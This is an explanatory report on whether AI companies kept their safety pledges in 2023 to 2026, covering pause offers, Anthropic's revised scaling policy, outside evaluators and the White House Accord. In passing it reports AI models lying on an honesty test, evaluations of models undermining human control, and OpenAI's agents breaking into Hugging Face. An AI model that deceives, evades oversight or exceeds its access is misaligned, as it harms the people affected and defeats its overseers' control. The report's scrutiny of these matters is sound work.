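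A pause would be a large sacrifice, because Anthropic would stop developing its most lucrative products. But "we expect" makes the statement a forecast rather than a promise, and the condition is hard to meet. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check the others. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause must also specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Until these points are settled, a company can say that the condition has not been met. If each company waits for the others to stop first, none will stop, even if all are sincere.

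Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would be told to pause work on similar models. The developers would resume work once they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. In one version, each developer would sign a contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses.

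American competition law may block a joint pause. Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever the reason for it, and Felstead warns that they might treat a joint pause the same way. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk. But a pause that others can rely on needs commitments, notifications, checks and penalties, and a court would take these as proof of an illegal agreement. The contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend but not clearly safe. A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the legal risk, though Felstead sees no sign of one coming soon. Meanwhile, a company could make a conditional offer to pause without much risk of having to honour it.

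In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, but that this did not mean halting training. He proposed three steps. The first is for each company to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, check whether it follows its safety practices, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what other companies did. The second is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it. The third is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

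Anthropic offered unconditionally to accept scrutiny, but not to slow down. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. That could embarrass the company and reduce its secrecy. Amodei thought that coordinated pacing would give developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, companies that slowed down together would avoid the largest disadvantage of slowing down alone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Companies could disagree for a long time about whether that condition was met.

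Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors work because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without such backing might find that a company had broken its promise but could not make the company keep it.

Altman said in July that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. In September he agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. The next day he wrote that companies don't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to start giving the public confidence in their safety. In the posts quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman commits OpenAI to outside scrutiny but not to any particular reduction in pace.

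Altman also told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because doing so would be "ill-advised" given concerns about AI safety. This commitment was specific and didn't depend on what competitors did. But OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a sale could come as early as 2027 if business went well, so the company may not have given up much.

Other leaders offered less. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding releases would delay some of a company's revenue, but its most capable systems would keep improving, so it would do little to reduce the risk of losing control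 of them during development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's call, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, which attributes no specific commitment to him.

By November Amodei seemed less open to a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he still wanted to slow it down. He may have meant an indefinite or one-sided halt, but an observer could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic's June offer still stood. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition doesn't depend on competitors, but Anthropic alone decides whether it has been met.

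The table lists the main offers, including the backing Amodei gave in June to government powers over dangerous AI, which Outlook India also describes.

| Speaker | Cost | Condition | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Government can intervene in the release of risky models | A law that covers everyone | The government |
| Anthropic, June | Slow down or temporarily pause | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same | Not settled |
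| Amodei, September | Outside scrutiny | None | No judge needed |
| Amodei, September | Slower progress | Developers coordinate, with government help where necessary | Embedded evaluators would check compliance |
| Altman, September | Outside scrutiny | None | No judge needed |
| Altman, September | No public share sale in 2026 | None | No judge needed |
| Amodei, November | Stop developing AI | Anthropic concludes that AI can't be built safely | Anthropic |

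### A pledge by researchers

Researchers could also make conditional offers without their employers. Under the proposal from May, each would sign a statement promising to stop work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at each frontier developer also signed. The proposal does not set either number. The suggested developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could keep the promise by taking leave or by doing only safety research at work.

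The organisers would verify where signatories worked but keep their names secret unless the pledge took effect. Meanwhile, a website would show how many people had signed at each company, without identifying the companies.

Choosing *N* would be difficult. Suppose that at one company only 30 researchers would be willing to walk out if 50 took part, because the others would feel exposed in so small a group. If 200 took part, 240 would be willing, and if 500 took part, 400 would be. A pledge would then succeed with *N* set at 200 but fail at 50 or 500. A survey that asked about only one number could therefore make researchers look unwilling to walk out when they merely disliked the terms.

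The pledge needs *N* signatures from each company, so the company with the fewest signatures also determines whether it takes effect. If everyone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day had signed this pledge instead, Anthropic would have had 533 signatures, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. All four would have met an *N* of 60. But thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing from the letter, so the pledge would probably not have taken effect.

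Such a pledge would show more about signatories' commitment than the letter does, because each would be offering to make a personal sacrifice on stated terms and for a stated time. People who walked out could lose income or their jobs, and a foreign researcher on an American work visa who was fired might have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Keeping the pledge secret would also make it better evidence, because signatories would get no public credit before they acted.

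Even so, signing would carry little expected cost while the pledge looked unlikely to take effect. A researcher who expected to lose $100,000 by walking out, and put the chance of having to do so at 1%, would face an expected cost of $1,000. At 50%, the expected cost would be $50,000. The proposal would let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, so what they did as the count approached *N* would reveal the most about their willingness to walk out. If signatures kept arriving, most people probably meant them, but if many people withdrew, fewer had been willing than the earlier total suggested.

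A failed pledge would also be informative, because it would support the claim that governments can't rely on researchers to bring about a slowdown. It wouldn't necessarily show that researchers opposed one. They might refuse because they feared for their visas, doubted that their names would stay secret or thought a walkout would achieve nothing. The proposal therefore goes a little too far in suggesting that a failed pledge would show researchers were reluctant to act and so weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself.

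### Offers whose conditions remain unmet

Even before anyone has met its condition, an offer like Anthropic's suggests which costs the company might accept and what it thinks stands in the way. The offer also gives competitors terms to respond to and makes it more embarrassing for the company to refuse if the condition is later met.

A company's offer to pause is only weak evidence that it would act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance the company is sincere. A sincere company would certainly make the offer, but an insincere one would make it 80% of the time, because it looks good and requires almost nothing of the company. Hearing the offer should raise the observer's confidence only to 56%. Now suppose the company also pays for a way to verify a pause and agrees to let an outsider decide when one begins. If 60% of sincere companies would do this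 but only 15% of insincere ones, the observer's confidence should rise to 83%.

Most of the Verona students who offered to cooperate conditionally also did so when real money was at stake, which is some reason to take such offers seriously. However, the unpaid survey missed many free riders. A few hidden free riders may not matter much in a large population, but one could be enough to make the others resume development when there are only a handful of frontier developers.

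A rival can test whether a company meant its offer by proposing a starting date, a specific reduction and a judge acceptable to both sides, with a government's approval if competition law requires it. If the company refuses terms that match its own offer, that is the first real evidence that the offer wasn't sincere.

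## Have AI companies done what they pledged to governments and in their own policies?

AI companies have already had to act on several earlier promises, though none has yet had to honour an offer to pause alongside its rivals. Companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. In 2024 they promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety policies, and in those policies some promised to stop work on a dangerous model until they had adequate safeguards.

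### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

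The White House created no way of checking whether the companies did these things. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the original text. Three of the questions cover the commitment to protect model weights: whether the company kept the weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it.

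A company got a point for a question if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76%. The whole team then settled the disagreements. Since about half of the answers were yes, two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scores depend a good deal on judgement.

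The average company scored 52% in the version Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, and 53% in another version that includes the detailed scores. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better.

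Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 got no points, and only Anthropic described a programme to detect insider threats. (The detailed scores also give Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%, but the text lists Palantir among the 11 companies with none.)

Wang and colleagues counted a lack of disclosure as failure, so the 17% measures how much evidence companies disclosed, and these low scores don't show that the weights were insecure. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it. Wang and colleagues argue that other companies could probably disclose more without helping thieves, because at least one company earned a point on each of the three security questions.

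Other scoring choices made companies look better. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated images and sound, but many of them made no models that produced either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Some companies may also have had little to fulfil on a strict reading, because the text that the first seven signed covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others released by then.

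All 16 companies had signed, so the scores can't show whether signing changed what they did. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare the signatories with similar companies that hadn't signed, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

### Were cheap promises kept more often?

The commitment to report publicly is the fairest test of whether companies kept easy promises more often than demanding ones. Companies had promised to publish this information, so not publishing it broke the promise. Four of the seven questions were about ordinary product information, such as what a model could do and what customers shouldn't use it for. The other three were about risks, and answering them meant paying for tests and publishing results that might embarrass the company or put off customers.

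The table shows how many companies earned each point. The last column covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

| What companies promised to publish | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 | 6 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 | 6 |
| Limitations | 12 | 5 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 | 5 |
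| Risks to society | 7 | 4 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 | 3 |

Companies earned 86% of the possible points for product information but only 35% of those for risks. The gap was much smaller among Forum members, at 92% and 67%, than among the other ten companies, at 83% and 17%. The companies with the most powerful models, which had the most to report, were much more likely to keep the harder part of the promise. Some of the other ten built few models of their own and may have thought there was little to test.

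Similar differences appear elsewhere in the scores. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because all belonged to a US government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, by giving its AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Cost doesn't fully explain which promises companies kept, however. Twelve companies earned a point for safety research, which can be expensive, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, even though that need not be expensive. Research may help a company recruit scientists and improve its products, so companies may have kept the promises that served their interests. Some commitments were also so vague that the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them.

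Even the demanding items in this list required fairly little of companies. None of the 30 questions covered whether a company had delayed a product or given up revenue for safety. Companies later addressed that possibility in their own policies.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a frontier safety framework by 10 February 2025. This is a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that 10 of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave no company a grade above B−.

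Some companies that missed the deadline published frameworks later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published frameworks as of December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. The six original signatories not on the list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

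The value of a published framework depends on what the company promises in it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that nine of the 12 companies had set conditions for halting the release of a model, and eight had set conditions for halting its development.

Many of these promises left the company free to decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Those industries developed their practices over decades, so the standard is demanding for policies that were at most two years old. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have scored much higher by copying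 one another.

Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise whether or not it pauses. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such flexibility may be sensible when nobody knows which safeguards future models will need, but the flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its promise. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, so in many cases nobody independent inside the company would check either.

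These scores measure only what companies wrote. A company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires, or it may ignore the framework.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

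Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made the promise more detailed. If a model could help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, Anthropic had to protect it with measures called ASL-3, which include defences against criminals stealing the model's weights. If those defences weren't ready, the company could use equally safe temporary measures, but it would not train models at least as capable as the one that needed protection. Anthropic wrote that if a model in training reached that level, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

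Anthropic's offer to act alone was already partly conditional on what other developers did. In a footnote, it wrote that if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because doing so would add little to the overall risk. It would then admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and press the US government to regulate them.

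Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces Anthropic's promise to pause whenever its safeguards fall short with a promise to delay in only two situations, and only for "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

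| Situation when safeguards fall short | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause training | Delay, but only while the lead lasts |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause training | Delay until Anthropic's are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay |

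These conditions leave out a major case, in which companies are close together and none has strong safeguards. Suppose three such companies are a few months apart and have all adopted Anthropic's policy. None would have to delay, because none has a clear lead and each has unsafe competitors, although each might be willing to delay if the others did. A conditional pledge like the one the 100 households could sign would solve this problem, because it would bind all three at once. Anthropic's policy includes no such pledge, and the company itself judges whether its conditions are met.

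Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Any company has that freedom, and the clarification doesn't promise that Anthropic will use it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version as of July, still contains an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the total risk from all AI developers is what matters to society. It says that if one company paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Much the same reasoning keeps a whaling fleet from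 limiting its catch until its rivals do.

A second argument is that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that the threat of a ruinous slowdown had put the company under enormous pressure to conclude that its models weren't dangerous. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's safety tests less trustworthy, because the people who decide the result would suffer from a bad one.

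The new version also adds some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outsiders must review any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must both approve the report.

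#### The objections

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thezvi objects that Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous, and asks how far the company broke its promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky concedes that people could easily have concluded that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause alone if necessary. He adds that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

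The promise was valuable largely because people believed it. An employee who joined Anthropic because of it, or a politician who thought that regulation could wait, relied on the company to stop even when that was expensive. The 2025 footnote had already addressed competition, so the problem was not new in 2026. In July 2024, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns.

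Anthropic openly changed the policy to withdraw its pause commitment, using a procedure the policy allowed, before the situation it feared had arisen. It therefore never had to make the full sacrifice the commitment could have required.

Anthropic carried out other expensive parts of the policy. By February 2026 it had ASL-3 protections in place and promised to maintain them. It had estimated that the security measures alone would occupy 5% to 10% of its employees. A company can assign that share of its staff to security and still keep up with its competitors, but a pause would have let them overtake it.

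Anthropic also reported some of its own lapses. Its change log (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 review in which the company admitted to finishing a round of safety tests three days late. In response, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The lapse was trivial, and the reason for the change may have been good, but the case shows how easily a company that writes its own rules can relax a deadline after missing it.

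### Other developers' promises

Like Anthropic, other companies tie their safeguards to their competitors' behaviour. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. If each company only has to be no worse than the others, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

Meta's policy can have this effect without mentioning rivals. In passages that METR quotes, Meta set its danger thresholds by how much a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. It promised to stop development if a model passed the critical threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. If a competitor had already released a model that could do the same damage, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable the catastrophe, and Meta might not have to stop.

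In at least one test, OpenAI measured how much more a model would help a novice make a known biological weapon than the tools available in 2021 would. A competitor's later release therefore can't make OpenAI's model look safer on that test.

A fixed threshold works only if the company applies it. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. According to Gallagher, xAI said the rule didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. She replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it writes and runs code than when it just chats.

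OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It admitted it had no robust way to test for that ability.

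That same month, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. When Gallagher asked for them, a spokesperson said the evaluation of the older model applied. The company later added that its further tests had confirmed the system was safe to launch.

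Gallagher wrote about these cases for the Midas Project, which campaigns on such issues. Each company had an explanation, and none clearly admitted breaking a rule. But in each case the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its rule meant, and no independent body could overrule it before the release. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September wouldn't have that power either.

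### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, used its July 2026 AI Safety Index to try to measure the overall trend. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using published policies, research, news reports and a survey that five of the companies completed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

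The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". In December 2025, METR had listed all four among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, so the presence of such a clause is little evidence of whether a company has weakened it.

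This finding is a judgement by reviewers who compared what companies had promised at different times. It doesn't mean that four companies built models they had promised not to build. Axios notes that the panel included prominent researchers who share the institute's concerns, and Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that release their model weights for others to use and inspect. Anthropic has published both its old and new policies, though, so readers can check the panel's judgement of that company themselves. Seven months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had also found that revisions had weakened some commitments without clear justification.

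Even if the institute is too severe, it identifies a problem that a count of signatures and published frameworks would miss. The number of companies with a framework rose from one in September 2023 to 12 in December 2025, while some of the strictest promises in those frameworks became weaker.

### From promises to legal duties

Governments have begun to make these frameworks legally binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will also require companies to publish and follow a safety framework. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice and sending a framework to the EU's AI Office.

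Under the American laws, a company that ignores its own framework may now have to pay a fine, which addresses one weakness of voluntary promises. A release like Grok Code Fast 1 could bring a fine if a court rejected the company's reading of its rule. But $1 million is a small sum for such companies. Gallagher compares it with OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion, and the same share of $100,000 would be 14 cents.

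These laws also largely let companies choose what to promise, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise promising less. Shortly before the California law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher reports that this document defines levels of risk but doesn't bind the company to particular safeguards, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Hostility to regulation is an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's decision, since the company had supported the law. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that companies with emissions targets were more likely to stop reporting on them in countries that required environmental disclosure.

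The European code goes further by setting minimum standards for content. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so they can't satisfy the code with a promise to act "as appropriate". The policy analyst Dean Ball sees an advantage in California's looser approach, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which safeguards are best. Gallagher largely accepts that lawmakers shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't think companies should write their own either. She suggests a system like American accounting's, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

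## What followed the AI leaders' calls in 2026 to slow down?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise depended on what competitors or governments did, so readers can check whether each company kept its promise without first deciding whether a condition was met.

### The promise and the negotiations

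Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check Anthropic's safety practices and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. Alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman also promised employee-level access. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

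Both companies then found this hard to put into a contract. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report in which two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of the people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

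The fear of a leak is reasonable, because the way a company trains a model can be valuable to a rival and essential to judging whether the model is safe. But Amodei and Altman presumably knew this in September, and that risk is a large part of why their promise was costly.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test AI models or the methods used to evaluate them, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings.

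| Assessor | Agreed work | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, on whether models try to undermine human control | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | Six weeks, on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings, but not about models used only inside OpenAI |
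| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected. A second METR assessment, of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models, is pending agreement on its scope.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project with the longest announced term. Its team will look for signs of subversion in training, in tests and in models OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI will provide relevant code, data and training results, and let the team question models saved partway through training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not merely because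 it is unfavourable. The team can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others.

Under the publication rules Thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, but no log Apollo can see shows this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo couldn't report the outage, but it could tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

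The main complaint is that this is much less than employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might find problems that nobody thought to mention.

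Thezvi raises the more basic objection that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first task Amodei gave embedded evaluators, so OpenAI would not have matched his pledge even if it had given the four teams everything they wanted for their projects. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour than the one it agreed to.

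Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said that it was retreating from Altman's promise of employee-like access, which one of them, Tomek Korbak, called "an awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary, given what Altman had said. The three have a dispute with OpenAI, which ostensibly fired them for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. But they knew how OpenAI dealt with outside evaluators, because they had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models.

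OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The claim that access will grow has some support, because OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about release decisions. If the pilots lead to employee-level access, OpenAI will have kept its promise late. The lack of standards is a weaker defence, because Altman had not made his promise depend on them and Anthropic had already admitted a team on much broader terms.

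### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

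Their scope is much wider than that of the teams at OpenAI, because METR can publish findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. They also have freer access to staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories the two organisations agreed in advance. METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far.

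METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or, generally, the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with other companies could leak the architecture, but says it will usually try to share details that matter enough to an assessment. Because of these limits, thezvi thinks Anthropic, too, has not given full employee-like access. That seems a little strict, since Amodei promised access like an employee's, and few employees of a large company can see everything. But most of what outsiders know about the arrangement comes from Anthropic, and METR's first reports from inside the company will be better evidence of how it works.

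Anthropic gives its other evaluators fewer rights than METR. It is setting up three levels of access, with METR at the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, is at the lowest, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Amodei's phrase "without editorial control" therefore does not describe every evaluator Anthropic uses.

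Both companies also choose who examines them, which raises concerns about independence. METR is a good choice in this respect because it takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic has also named as an evaluator, is a less obvious choice. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, but it and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together.

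Anthropic took about five weeks to deliver most of what Amodei had promised, while OpenAI took about nine weeks to deliver part of it. OpenAI resembled the conditional cooperators in Zurich, who mostly gave a little less than others did, but one case isn't enough to establish that the cause was the same.

### The White House Accord

OpenAI said that its pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. thezvi points out that it did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is easier to satisfy than the pledge, and OpenAI's choice to measure itself against the Accord resembles what some companies did when they replaced their 2020 emissions targets with new goals.

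President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the four things that the one-page text asks of each company:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
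- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this

The Accord's signatories said they would carry out these commitments whether or not the law required it, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no participation threshold. Some guests at the signing did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 White House commitments.

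The Accord covers roughly the first of Amodei's three steps but does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one hired a demanding auditor and the other a lenient one.

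At first the Accord also set no deadlines. On 3 December, administration officials met the six companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI. The Standard reports that, according to the White House, they agreed to two deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

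None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, so the Accord isn't yet evidence of whether the companies keep their word. Meeting the deadlines would also require fairly little of them, mainly staff time, auditors' fees and some loss of secrecy.

### Pauses and a shelved release

By then, the companies had borne larger costs, which none of them had specifically promised to bear. Most of these costs followed accidents with their own AI agents.

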